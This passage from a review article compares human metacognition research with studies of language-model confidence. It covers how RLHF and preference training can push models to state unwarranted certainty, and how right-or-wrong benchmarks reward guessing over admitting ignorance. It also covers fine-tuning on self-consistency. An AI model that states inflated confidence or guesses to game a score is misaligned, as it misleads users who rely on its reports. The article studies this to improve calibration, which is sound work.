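M-ratio, the usual measure of discrimination relative to task skill, showed no significant change in the same data (p = .22). Boundy-Singer and colleagues argue that M-ratio is unsuitable for detecting this kind of learning. They simulated people whose monitoring changed by a known amount and tested how well each measure recovered the change. The correlation between the true change and the change in M-ratio from the first quarter of trials to the last was −0.01. It was 0.47 for a version of their own model fitted to each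 quarter separately, and 0.77 for the version with a changing parameter.

If M-ratio can't detect learning, earlier negative results may be only weak evidence against it. However, the test favoured the paper's own model, because that model generated the simulated data. M-ratio also assumes that all trials are about equally hard, which isn't true of trials with six different contrasts.

Noise is also part of the problem. Boundy-Singer and colleagues describe the challenge as detecting a change within a few hundred trials, and a quarter of that is very little data for a measure as unreliable as Rahnev found M-ratio to be. Noise matters less in studies with thousands of trials per person. It also matters less in large groups, because random errors in individual scores mostly cancel when averaged over hundreds of people, as Haddara and Rahnev could do. But more trials don't remove the problem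 completely, since the 38 people in the Texas team's own experiments each did 3,000 trials and M-ratio still showed no change.

A later experiment makes it unlikely that the choice of measure explains the whole disagreement. In *Skilled but Unaware of It*, Ge, Cheng and Chen (2025) trained people on a visual motion task for five days, also with 3,000 trials, and collected confidence ratings before and after. Perception improved, but metacognition did not keep pace. Using the same model of confidence as Boundy-Singer and colleagues, they found that people's uncertainty about their decisions had increased. They made this comparison at matched levels of perceptual difficulty, so better perception doesn't explain the increase. The model can therefore detect monitoring getting worse with practice as well as better.

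### The kind of feedback, its timing and the difficulty of the task

People in the Texas experiments received feedback on their confidence through their earnings, whereas Haddara and Rahnev's participants learned only whether their answers were right. Carpenter and colleagues had emphasized a similar difference, since only the group that earned points for its confidence ratings improved. But for someone who knows the payment rule, the two kinds of feedback carry the same information, because a person who reports high confidence and then learns the answer was wrong can work out the penalty.

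The replication of Carpenter and colleagues' study paid people for accurate confidence in every session, which could have helped by making them care more about their ratings, but it found no gain in M-ratio.

The timing of feedback is a more plausible explanation. A total after 50 trials shows whether someone has been too confident overall, but gives little indication of which ratings were wrong. Immediate feedback lets people connect the outcome with what they have just seen. That may be necessary for learning to tell their correct answers from their errors, but it can't be sufficient, because Haddara and Rahnev's participants had immediate feedback for a week without learning to do so.

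Task difficulty also seems to matter. Luo and Liu (2023) randomly assigned people to receive feedback after each trial or no feedback, in a hard perceptual task with 82 people and an easy one with 90. The feedback group had better discrimination relative to task skill than the no-feedback group on the easy task, but worse on the hard one.

This seems to be the opposite of what Boundy-Singer and colleagues found because the two studies mean different things by "hard". Luo and Liu varied how hard it was to get the answer right, while Boundy-Singer and colleagues varied how hard it was to judge the reliability of the evidence. If every pattern is equally faint, for instance, the right answer can be hard to find even though the reliability of the evidence is trivial to judge.

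### Learning which kinds of trial go wrong

This distinction could reconcile most of the results. Suppose a person sees 100 sharp patterns and gets 90 right, then sees 100 faint ones and gets 60 right. At first they report 75% confidence in every answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Feedback then teaches them to report 90% for sharp patterns and 60% for faint ones. AUROC across all 200 answers rises to 0.70, but it is still 0.5 within each set of 100. The person has learned which kind of trial they get wrong more often, but still can't tell a right answer from a wrong one of the same kind.

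To learn this way, people only need a separate confidence level for each kind of trial they can recognise, and right-or-wrong feedback is enough to teach them that. This learning should help most when trials differ in reliability, as they did in the Texas experiment with six contrasts. In the paid training studies, a program kept accuracy near 75% throughout, so people had much less to learn in this way. The idea would explain where Boundy-Singer and colleagues saw the largest gain, but it remains a hypothesis because nobody in these studies separated the gain between contrasts from the gain within them.

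In one experiment, 73 participants judged which way the average direction of moving dots had shifted between two clouds. The dots within each cloud moved in slightly different directions. People tend to be less confident when the directions spread widely, even when their answers are just as accurate. After three training sessions, the spread affected participants' confidence less. This happened with and without feedback, so practice alone seems to have been enough.

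The experimenters found no gain in meta-d′, the sensitivity implied by people's confidence ratings, and concluded that the change was coarse and hadn't improved insight into individual decisions. But they calculated meta-d′ separately for each width of spread, so it could not detect an improvement that came from treating narrow and wide clouds more appropriately. The result suggests that people became no better at telling correct answers from errors among similar trials. It doesn't show whether their confidence became more informative across all trials together.

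Some studies report better monitoring from training alone. In *Cognitive training increases sensitivity to internal uncertainty during decision-making*, two groups of 34 people practised reproducing the direction of moving dots over three sessions. One group chose which of two stimuli to respond to, and the other followed instructions. Metacognition improved in both groups on a related test, but so did performance. Without an untrained group, it's hard to know how much of the gain came from taking the test a second time.

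### Memory predictions and reminders

The broader literature on training can't settle the question, mainly because it relies heavily on questionnaires and interviews, which produced 60 of the 83 effects that Zhai and colleagues pooled. Scores from these methods depend partly on how people describe their own thinking, and someone can learn to describe it better without becoming better at spotting errors.

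The average effect on behavioural measures of confidence level was 0.49 standard deviations, which was significant but based on only six studies. The effect on discrimination, measured without correcting for task skill, was not significant. Zhai and colleagues compared training with and without feedback only on questionnaire and interview scores, where training with feedback had the larger effect (0.87 versus 0.39), so the comparison doesn't show whether feedback improves discrimination.

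People tend to get better at predicting what they will remember as they repeat a learning task. West, Kuhns and colleagues (2024), in *Increased metamemory accuracy with practice does not require practice with metamemory*, found that this improvement doesn't depend on practice in making the predictions. This suggests that some improvement can come from experience with the task, without training in confidence.

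In recent experiments, people predicted their recall of individual items and then saw each prediction beside the actual result. This feedback alone didn't correct their illusions about which items they would remember.

Correcting a general level of confidence is easier, and can be useful in itself. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) studied when people rely on their memory and when they set reminders. Participants had to remember where to drag certain numbered circles on a screen. They could earn 10 points for each correct circle from memory, or fewer points with reminders. Someone who gets 60% right from memory and 100% right with reminders should choose reminders whenever each correct circle then earns more than 6 points. People in earlier studies of this task used reminders more than they should have.

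The training consisted of five practice trials in which people predicted their performance and then saw how they had done. In an experiment with 164 people, the training made their predictions more accurate and their use of reminders closer to the best strategy. A second experiment, with 416 people, had the same result, and making predictions without feedback didn't help.

Ngai and Gilbert measured the gap between how well people thought they would do and how well they did, so the result concerns confidence level. Participants needed to judge their overall performance accurately to decide between memory and reminders in general, but to decide which circles needed a reminder, they would have had to know which ones they were likely to forget.

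Better calibration doesn't always change behaviour, either. Ngai and Gilbert describe an earlier experiment in which nine trials of similar training improved people's predictions but not their use of reminders. In their own version, they added a bonus for the top-scoring half of participants and made the task more sensitive, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

### What this predicts for language models

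If language models learn as people do, training on right-or-wrong outcomes should correct their confidence level with few examples. Any gain in discrimination should come later and be largest on mixed sets of questions. A model that is right on 90% of geography questions and 60% of case law questions could raise its AUROC to 0.70 by stating those two numbers as its confidence, like the person with sharp and faint patterns. The gain should shrink or disappear when researchers calculate AUROC within each subject. An experiment that reports only a single AUROC for a mixed test can't show whether the model learned which subjects it gets wrong more often or which of its answers within a subject are wrong.

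There are good reasons to doubt that the comparison between people and models will hold, and one is the number of examples. To have an 80% chance of detecting that accuracy is 80% on one kind of question and 70% on another, a learner needs about 290 outcomes of each kind. Learning one such difference at a time, a person who does 3,000 trials could learn only a handful, while a model with 100,000 marked answers could learn well over a hundred. When the distinctions between kinds of question become fine enough, they begin to look like knowledge of individual errors. The negative results in people may partly reflect how little data a person can get through in a week.

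Training also works differently on a model. Haddara and Rahnev found that people used feedback to change their strategy, and saw no sign that it improved their sensitivity automatically. Training directly adjusts a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve its score, so the model doesn't have to choose a better strategy. This is closer to the automatic process for which Haddara and Rahnev found no evidence. The adjustments also stay in place when training ends, whereas the feedback group's advantage in the working-memory study was gone by the final test. But the adjustments can also change the model's answers, which makes it harder to hold accuracy steady than with human volunteers.

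People's errors in perceptual tasks also differ from a model's factual errors. The noise in a perceptual task is new on every trial, so people learn little about their next answer from hearing that the last one was wrong. A model that has a fact wrong will often get it wrong again. Feedback on that question could teach the model to lower its confidence in its answer, or teach it the correct answer. Only a test on new questions would show whether it had learned anything more general about its errors.

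Finally, the prediction depends on what the training feedback is based on. People in these experiments learned whether their answers were right, or earned money based on whether they were right. Developers can reward a model for other things, such as how much a human rater likes its answer. If raters prefer answers that sound certain, that reward could raise the model's confidence even when its accuracy stays the same.

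## How RLHF changes a model's confidence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to write answers that people rate highly, and developers use it on most of the popular chatbots. There is good evidence that RLHF can make a model overconfident, but much less evidence that it makes the model worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### How the training works

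Before RLHF, a model is pretrained to predict the next token in a large body of text. The penalty for each prediction is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "Paris" comes next in 70% of similar passages, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "Paris" a probability of 70%. A penalty with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and it pushes token probabilities towards calibration during pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues formalise this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If scaling the probabilities of the model's more likely outputs up or down would bring them closer to the true frequencies, it would also reduce the penalty, so training should already have made that change.

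RLHF then adds three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a single score, R(x, y).
3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

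In the second step, training minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = −log σ(R(x, y_chosen) − R(x, y_rejected))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a difference in scores into a predicted chance that people prefer the chosen answer. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

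Nothing in this procedure checks a confidence report against the truth. If an answer ends with "Confidence: 90%", the reward model scores those words along with the rest of the text, and it has no answer key. Suppose it gives an answer q points for its content and adds b points in proportion to the stated confidence c:

R = q + b × c

The model's true chance of being right doesn't appear in this formula, so if b is positive, the best confidence to report is 100%, whether the answer is right or wrong. A little of this pressure would raise the confidence level. Enough pressure would give every answer the same confidence, and AUROC would fall to 0.5.

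RLHF also affects token probabilities, even when the model states no confidence. Suppose a pretrained model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and the reward model scores A higher. Average reward rises with the probability of A, so the model would maximize it by answering A every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which tends to keep the probability below 100%, but that probability no longer has to match how often A is right.

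### A preference for assured answers

How much RLHF raises a model's stated confidence depends on which answers raters prefer and reward models score highly. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), one open-source reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, answers with an expression of certainty 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. Under the formula above, these averages predict that people would choose a plain answer over a hedged one 99.7% of the time.

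This reward model scored plain answers higher than emphatic ones, so it didn't favour expressions of certainty in themselves. But people relied on plain answers almost as often as emphatic ones (86% of the time versus 89%), and on hedged answers only 10% of the time. A model that learns to stop hedging will therefore seem nearly as sure as one that emphasises its certainty.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested numerical confidence more directly. They took pairs of answers from a benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better, and added random confidence scores to them. For both better and worse answers, the reward models consistently rated a copy with a confidence score between 7 and 10 above an identical copy with a score between 0 and 3. When the worse answer had the high confidence score and the better answer had the low one, the reward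 models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the scores.

The reward models had probably learned a general preference for confident language, which then extended to numerical confidence scores. The preference probably didn't come from raters judging those scores, because the usual comparison data contain few answers that include them.

Leng and colleagues also compared two publicly available RLHF models with their pre-RLHF versions on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The earlier versions used a wide range of confidence scores, while the RLHF versions gave mostly high ones. Such overconfidence may have other causes besides raters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

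### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

Kalai and colleagues describe another pressure towards unwarranted certainty, which comes from the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a chance p of being right, its expected scores are

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

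"I don't know": 0

When a benchmark gives no credit for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, a guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance, and its expected score is higher if it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks used this kind of grading. The tenth gave partial credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a mediocre answer containing false claims.

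Reporter C from the opening example is right on 40 of its 50 stronger answers and 20 of its 50 weaker ones. Under right-or-wrong grading, it scores 60 points if it answers everything and 40 if it declines the weaker half. Yet declining would help the user, because "I don't know" is a kind of low-confidence report, and here it would mark the questions on which most of C's answers are wrong.

To remove the incentive to guess, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

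p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9 points. With a penalty of 1, Reporter C would score 20 points for answering everything and 30 for declining the weaker half. Developers could also ask the same question at several thresholds and see where the model stops answering, which would give them a rough measure of its confidence.

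Right-or-wrong grading affects whether a model answers at all, but not the confidence it states, because the score is the same whether the model says 60% or 95%. This grading can therefore explain why models guess when they don't know the answer, but the preference for assured language better explains why they state high numbers when asked for their confidence.

### What a single temperature can repair

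The best-known evidence that RLHF harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plots the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but afterward they didn't. Kalai and colleagues reprint the two plots as an example of a model losing the calibration that pretraining tends to produce. The plots don't measure discrimination, so they don't show whether the model also became worse at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct.

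An earlier experiment suggests that much of the ranking may survive. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked very badly calibrated. They then adjusted its temperature, a single number T that controls how concentrated its probabilities are:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Here pᵢ is the original probability of option i, and the sum runs over all the options. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher temperature flattens them. Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of 2.5, which largely repaired calibration on three evaluations.

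With two answer options, this temperature lowers 99% confidence to 86% and 95% to 76%. Every confidence value falls, but their order stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. If such a correction restores calibration, RLHF had mostly made the probabilities more extreme while keeping much of the information in them. If RLHF had scrambled the ranking, answers marked 95% might be no more accurate than answers marked 60%, and no temperature could make both numbers right. Kadavath and colleagues also point to an earlier study of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like an ordinary language model at a lower temperature.

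The argument is weaker when questions have more than two options, because changing the temperature can then change how the questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives the four options of one question probabilities of 60%, 14%, 13% and 13%, and those of another 55%, 43%, 1% and 1%. It is more confident in its answer to the first question, but at a temperature of 2.5 its confidence falls to 38% on the first and 43% on the second. The correction can therefore improve or harm AUROC as well as calibration.

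A low ECE after the correction doesn't measure discrimination either, as Reporter B showed by stating 60% for everything. Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick experiment and didn't report discrimination before and after RLHF. They also warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways a temperature adjustment can't fix.

Later work suggests that one temperature is often not enough. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts, and they trained a system that sets a separate temperature for each token. It improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods. Because separate temperatures can reorder answers, their success is weaker evidence that the original ranking was sound than the success of a single temperature would be.

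A confidence measure can discriminate poorly even after a correction makes it well calibrated. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a measure based on an RLHF model's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.182 and an AUROC of 0.599. A correction similar to temperature scaling cut ECE to 0.021, but the Brier score only fell from 0.285 to 0.247, slightly better than the 0.25 that stating 50% for every answer would have scored. The paper concludes that RLHF preserves discrimination while destroying calibration, but these figures describe the model only after RLHF, when its discrimination was low, so they can't show whether RLHF preserved it.

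*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) reports more encouraging results for 14 chat models. The study measured the probability each model gave to its chosen option on multiple-choice questions. Most models were clearly overconfident, but AUROC ranged from 0.52 for the weakest model to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. More accurate models tended to have higher AUROC (r = 0.83), but calibration error was not significantly correlated with accuracy.

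Plaut and colleagues infer that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. Their results show that useful information remains, but not how much was lost, because they didn't test the same models before fine-tuning. Part of the link between accuracy and AUROC is also expected, since better answers raise AUROC by themselves.

### Stated confidence in RLHF models

If RLHF distorts token probabilities, a model's stated confidence might be a better guide to whether its answers are right. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the two in five RLHF models. They used agreement among ten sampled answers to each question in place of token probabilities, which some of the models didn't provide. They also asked each model to state an answer and the probability that it was right.

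The table gives their results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. "Selective accuracy" is the model's accuracy on its most confident answers, averaged over smaller and smaller shares of them. It is higher when the model ranks its right answers above its wrong ones by confidence, but unlike AUROC it also depends directly on how many answers are right.

| Model | ECE, sampled | ECE, stated | Selective accuracy, sampled | Selective accuracy, stated |
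|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in all five models, but selective accuracy improved in only two. Asking for a numerical confidence therefore improved calibration without reliably improving how well confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones.

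Calibration improved further when the models listed several guesses with a probability for each, a method Tian and colleagues adapted from psychological research on overconfidence. When ChatGPT gave four guesses instead of one on science questions, its ECE fell from 0.234 to 0.065. Its selective accuracy rose only from 0.744 to 0.763, so here too most of the benefit was in calibration.

Temperature scaling improved the sampled confidence less than it had improved that of Kadavath and colleagues' model. On the science questions, it reduced ChatGPT's ECE from 0.256 to 0.180. This may partly be due to the sampling, because if all ten answers agree, the estimated probability is 100% and no temperature can lower it.

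These comparisons are between two ways of measuring confidence in models already trained with RLHF, so they don't show how RLHF changed stated confidence. Tian and colleagues also compared Llama-70B's token probabilities before and after RLHF, and both ECE and selective accuracy generally got worse. A change in confidence level alone wouldn't reduce selective accuracy, so this is some evidence that RLHF also made the model worse at ranking its answers by confidence. But selective accuracy could also have fallen because the model got fewer answers right.

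### A fix for the reward and its effect on ranking

Leng and colleagues tried to correct the reward instead of the finished model. In one method, they retrained the reward model on copies of answers with different confidence scores, so that it favoured high confidence on the answers people had chosen and low confidence on the ones they had rejected. In another method, they removed the confidence statement from each answer, scored what was left, and calculated a new reward:

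r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If an answer scores one point above the average, stating 100% earns an extra point and stating 0% loses one. The incentive reverses for answers below the average.

Neither method needs an answer key, so both are easy to use. But they teach the model to be confident when the reward model gives its answer a high score, and a high-scoring answer can be wrong. The second method also isn't a proper scoring rule, because its reward is linear in s. The model therefore maximizes its reward by always reporting either 100% or 0%, however uncertain it is.

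The methods clearly improved calibration but had no clear effect on discrimination. When Llama3-8B answered without writing out its reasoning, both methods gave a lower ECE than standard PPO on all six datasets. AUROC was higher than with PPO in seven of the twelve comparisons and lower in five. On everyday-knowledge questions, for instance, the second method reduced ECE from 0.173 to 0.046, while AUROC rose only from 0.582 to 0.584.

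Leng and colleagues also measured how standard PPO changed the models. Their figures are more mixed than their summary, which reports higher ECE and lower AUROC. They tested Llama3-8B on six datasets, with and without written reasoning. ECE fell in nine of the twelve cases, and AUROC rose in six and fell in six. When Mistral-7B answered directly, ECE rose on five of the six datasets, but never by more than 0.02. AUROC was often close to 0.5 even before PPO, so these small models had little discrimination to lose.

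Confidence can also rise while ECE falls. On school mathematics problems with written reasoning, PPO raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered its ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, or 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. In that case, the model became slightly more confident, and its calibration improved only because it got more answers right.

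### Recent measurements of calibration and discrimination

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found the same pattern with a different kind of training, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that is given extra information, such as a worked solution. On science questions, one version of this training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31% to 49% and its average stated confidence from 90% to 97%. ECE fell from 0.587 to 0.486 even though confidence rose. They attribute the rise to the model learning to imitate the copy's confidence, which the extra information justifies, without having that information itself.

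Studies of preference training still often report only calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. They attribute the difference to DPO's lack of a proper scoring rule, which the other two kinds of training use. Their comparison of calibration doesn't show whether DPO also affected how well the model's confidence ranked its answers.

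Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured both. They trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data, which covered seven sets of questions and included self-checks asking the model whether its own answers were correct. They defined confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen option on questions with fixed options, and the probability it gave "Yes" in a self-check on the others. GRPO, in the table below, is a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to PPO.

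| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |

Xie, Liu and Yao found that GRPO and DPO both reduced average ECE, which they attribute to better accuracy. GRPO left average AUROC almost unchanged, while DPO lowered it slightly. Of these changes, only the drop in AUROC under DPO supports their conclusion that both methods degraded the model's confidence. DPO's effect also varied by task. AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629 on school mathematics but rose from 0.809 to 0.850 on a sentence-completion task.

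The experiment probably understates what reinforcement learning does to a pretrained model, because Qwen3-4B had already been trained with it. Before the new training, its confidence was close to zero on some groups of answers and jumped to nearly 100% on others. A right-or-wrong reward would produce this pattern. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the model gets a point for correctly judging whether it is. A model that always outputs "Yes" averages 0.70 points, while one that outputs "Yes" 70% of the time averages only 0.58. Training with this reward therefore pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 100% for every answer that is more likely right than wrong, and towards zero for the rest.

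The results of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check are also mixed. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports a 5.5% rise in AUROC on the kind of question used in training and almost no change on others. Li, Du and colleagues found in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) that the AUROC of confidence measured before the model began reasoning fell from 0.594 to 0.320.

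None of these experiments changed confidence while keeping the answers fixed, so changes in accuracy could account for some of the changes in AUROC. Still, they suggest that how training scores a confidence judgment matters a great deal. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data as GRPO and DPO raised Qwen3-4B's AUROC by 0.073. It used the same −log q penalty as pretraining, which is lowest on average when the model gives "Yes" a 70% probability for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

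## Fine-tuning a model to state how consistent its answers are

Self-consistency is a useful sign of which answers to trust, but measuring it takes many runs of the model for every question. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sampled repeatedly only on training questions. They then trained two models to give a single answer along with a confidence number based on self-consistency. Both calibration and discrimination improved, and in a further experiment they traced the two improvements to different parts of the training target.

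The approach goes back to *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), which trained GPT-3 to state its average accuracy on each type of arithmetic question. Steyvers and colleagues instead based each question's target on the model's own answers to that question.

### From ten answers to one number

One of their questions asks which of ten processes causes the colours in a soap bubble. The right answer is option E, interference. The training example for this question takes five steps to make:

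1. The model answers the question ten times. Suppose it picks interference eight times and refraction twice.
2. Its self-consistency, or consistency score, is therefore 8/10.
3. The researchers look up how often the most common answer is right across all questions in the dataset with that score. In the example they give, a score of 8/10 goes with an accuracy of only 35%.
4. They add a small random number between −0.05 and 0.05. If it is −0.02, the target confidence is 0.33.
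5. They train the model to reply that the answer is E and that its confidence score is 0.33.

As a formula, the target confidence is

ĉ = a(s) + ε

where s is the consistency score, a(s) is the accuracy observed at that score, and ε is the random number. The noise is there to stop the model from memorising a few fixed values. On the trivia questions, GPT-4.1-mini stated 81 different confidence values after training with noise and only 12 after training without it, although neither AUROC nor ECE changed measurably.

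If the model had picked refraction eight times, the training example would have contained the answer "refraction" with the same confidence of about 0.35. The answer key affects the target only through the average a(s), so the example doesn't show whether the model's answer to this question is right. Training is therefore unlikely to change the model's accuracy, which makes any change in AUROC easier to interpret.

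Steyvers and colleagues built small training sets of 2,000 questions from MMLU-PRO (college-level multiple choice), 2,000 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 800 from TriviaQA. The model often gave the same answer all ten times, so they removed many of those questions to make the spread of consistency scores more even. They filtered the test questions in the same way, which made them harder than the full datasets. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer was correct for 46% of questions in the full dataset but 23% in the test set.

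### Results on familiar and new subjects

The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results before and after training. For the top three rows, the researchers trained a separate model on each dataset and tested it on new questions from that dataset. For the bottom three, they trained one model on all three datasets and tested it on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench).

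| Test set | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-PRO | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.05 | 30% → 33% |
| GSM8K | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.04 | 21% → 21% |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.08 | 49% → 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 81% → 78% |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 69% → 68% |
| LegalBench | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 58% → 62% |

On the datasets used in training, AUROC rose by 0.17 on average (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.20), while accuracy didn't change significantly. Better answers therefore can't explain the rise in AUROC, though they might in many of the RLHF comparisons.

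The fall in ECE is real, but the choice of test questions makes it look larger. An ECE of 0.75 with 21% accuracy means that the untrained model stated about 96% confidence on average. If it had stated the same confidence on the full GSM8K dataset, where its accuracy was 46%, its ECE would have been about 0.50.

Comparing the trained model's stated confidence with the untrained model's consistency scores gives a rough test of whether the training added knowledge. On the same test sets, the consistency scores had an AUROC of 0.71 on MMLU-PRO, 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.79 on TriviaQA. The trained model's stated confidence came close on MMLU-PRO and GSM8K but didn't reach those scores, so better reporting of information the model already held is enough to explain those gains. On TriviaQA, the stated confidence did better than the consistency scores, at 0.83. The training could have added knowledge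 there, but ten samples give a coarse and noisy consistency score, and a model that learns the general pattern can smooth out some of the noise.

Discrimination also improved on new subjects, but by less, 0.05 on average (0.02 to 0.07). Variety in the training data seems to matter for this. Training only on GSM8K lowered AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.75 to 0.71. Training only on TriviaQA cut accuracy on GSM8K from 21% to 6%, so the training can also make answers less accurate on subjects it didn't cover.

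Calibration on new subjects was less reliable. ECE improved on medicine and law but nearly doubled on TruthfulQA, probably because the model had become underconfident. It had trained on questions it mostly got wrong, many of them with ten options, whereas TruthfulQA is much easier and offers only two. Lin and colleagues had the same problem when they tested GPT-3 on questions easier than its training set.

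Steyvers and colleagues found broadly similar results with Llama 3.1 70B, with some differences:

- On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.11, but AUROC barely moved, from 0.73 to 0.74. The training changed the confidence level without helping users find the errors.
- On MMLU-PRO, AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.73, but accuracy also rose from 38% to 45%, so better answers may account for a little of the gain.
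- The improvement on medical questions was much larger than GPT-4.1-mini's, with AUROC rising from 0.54 to 0.71 and ECE falling from 0.27 to 0.09.
- On TruthfulQA, AUROC hardly changed (0.66 to 0.67), and ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.18.

### Where the two improvements came from

The training target combines the consistency score, which ranks the questions, with the answer key, which is used to convert each score into a realistic probability. To separate their effects, Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini again on the unconverted scores. For the soap bubble question, the target would be about 0.80 instead of 0.35.

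| Test set | AUROC, raw consistency | AUROC, converted | ECE before training | ECE, raw consistency | ECE, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-PRO | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Leaving out the conversion did not significantly change AUROC, but it raised ECE by 0.27 on average. The model learned to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones using the consistency scores, and it needed the answer key only to get the confidence level right.

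That is to be expected if accuracy rises with consistency, because the conversion then only relabels the scores, as in the change from Reporter D to Reporter C. The conversion amounts to a lookup table with about ten entries for each dataset. Developers could train a model on raw consistency and apply the table to its reports afterwards, and they would probably get much the same result.

Training on raw consistency also lowered the confidence level, so the separation is incomplete. The untrained model stated high confidence in nearly every answer, whereas consistency scores are often low. On each of the three datasets, training on raw consistency produced a little over half of the total fall in ECE, and the conversion produced the rest.

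Training on raw consistency gave the model no information about which answers were right, yet it produced the whole gain in AUROC. The model therefore can't have learned from feedback on its mistakes, as people were supposed to do in the trial-by-trial experiments. It learned to predict how much its answers would vary and to state that prediction as its confidence. The spread of its answers already contained that information, but before training, its stated confidence on MMLU-PRO and GSM8K conveyed almost none of it.

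It may also explain why discrimination carried over to new subjects more reliably than calibration did. Varied answers suggest an error in most subjects, but the accuracy that corresponds to a given consistency score differs between subjects. A conversion from score to accuracy that is right for one dataset can therefore be badly wrong for another. On the full datasets, GPT-4.1-mini's raw consistency scores had an ECE of 0.29 on MMLU-PRO and 0.08 on TriviaQA.

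An earlier experiment with a very similar method seems to contradict the result. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) trained models to state their confidence using one of five phrases, from "very low" to "very high". When they left out the conversion to observed accuracy, the AUROC of a small Llama model on questions about social situations fell from 0.784 to 0.680. The conversion made little or no difference for two smaller models that were already well calibrated.

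The five phrases probably explain the drop. Each phrase covers 20 percentage points, so raw scores of 85% and 100% both become "very high confidence". If the conversion changes those scores to 50% and 75%, they become "medium" and "high", and the model learns to tell them apart. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this rounding by using numbers.

### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

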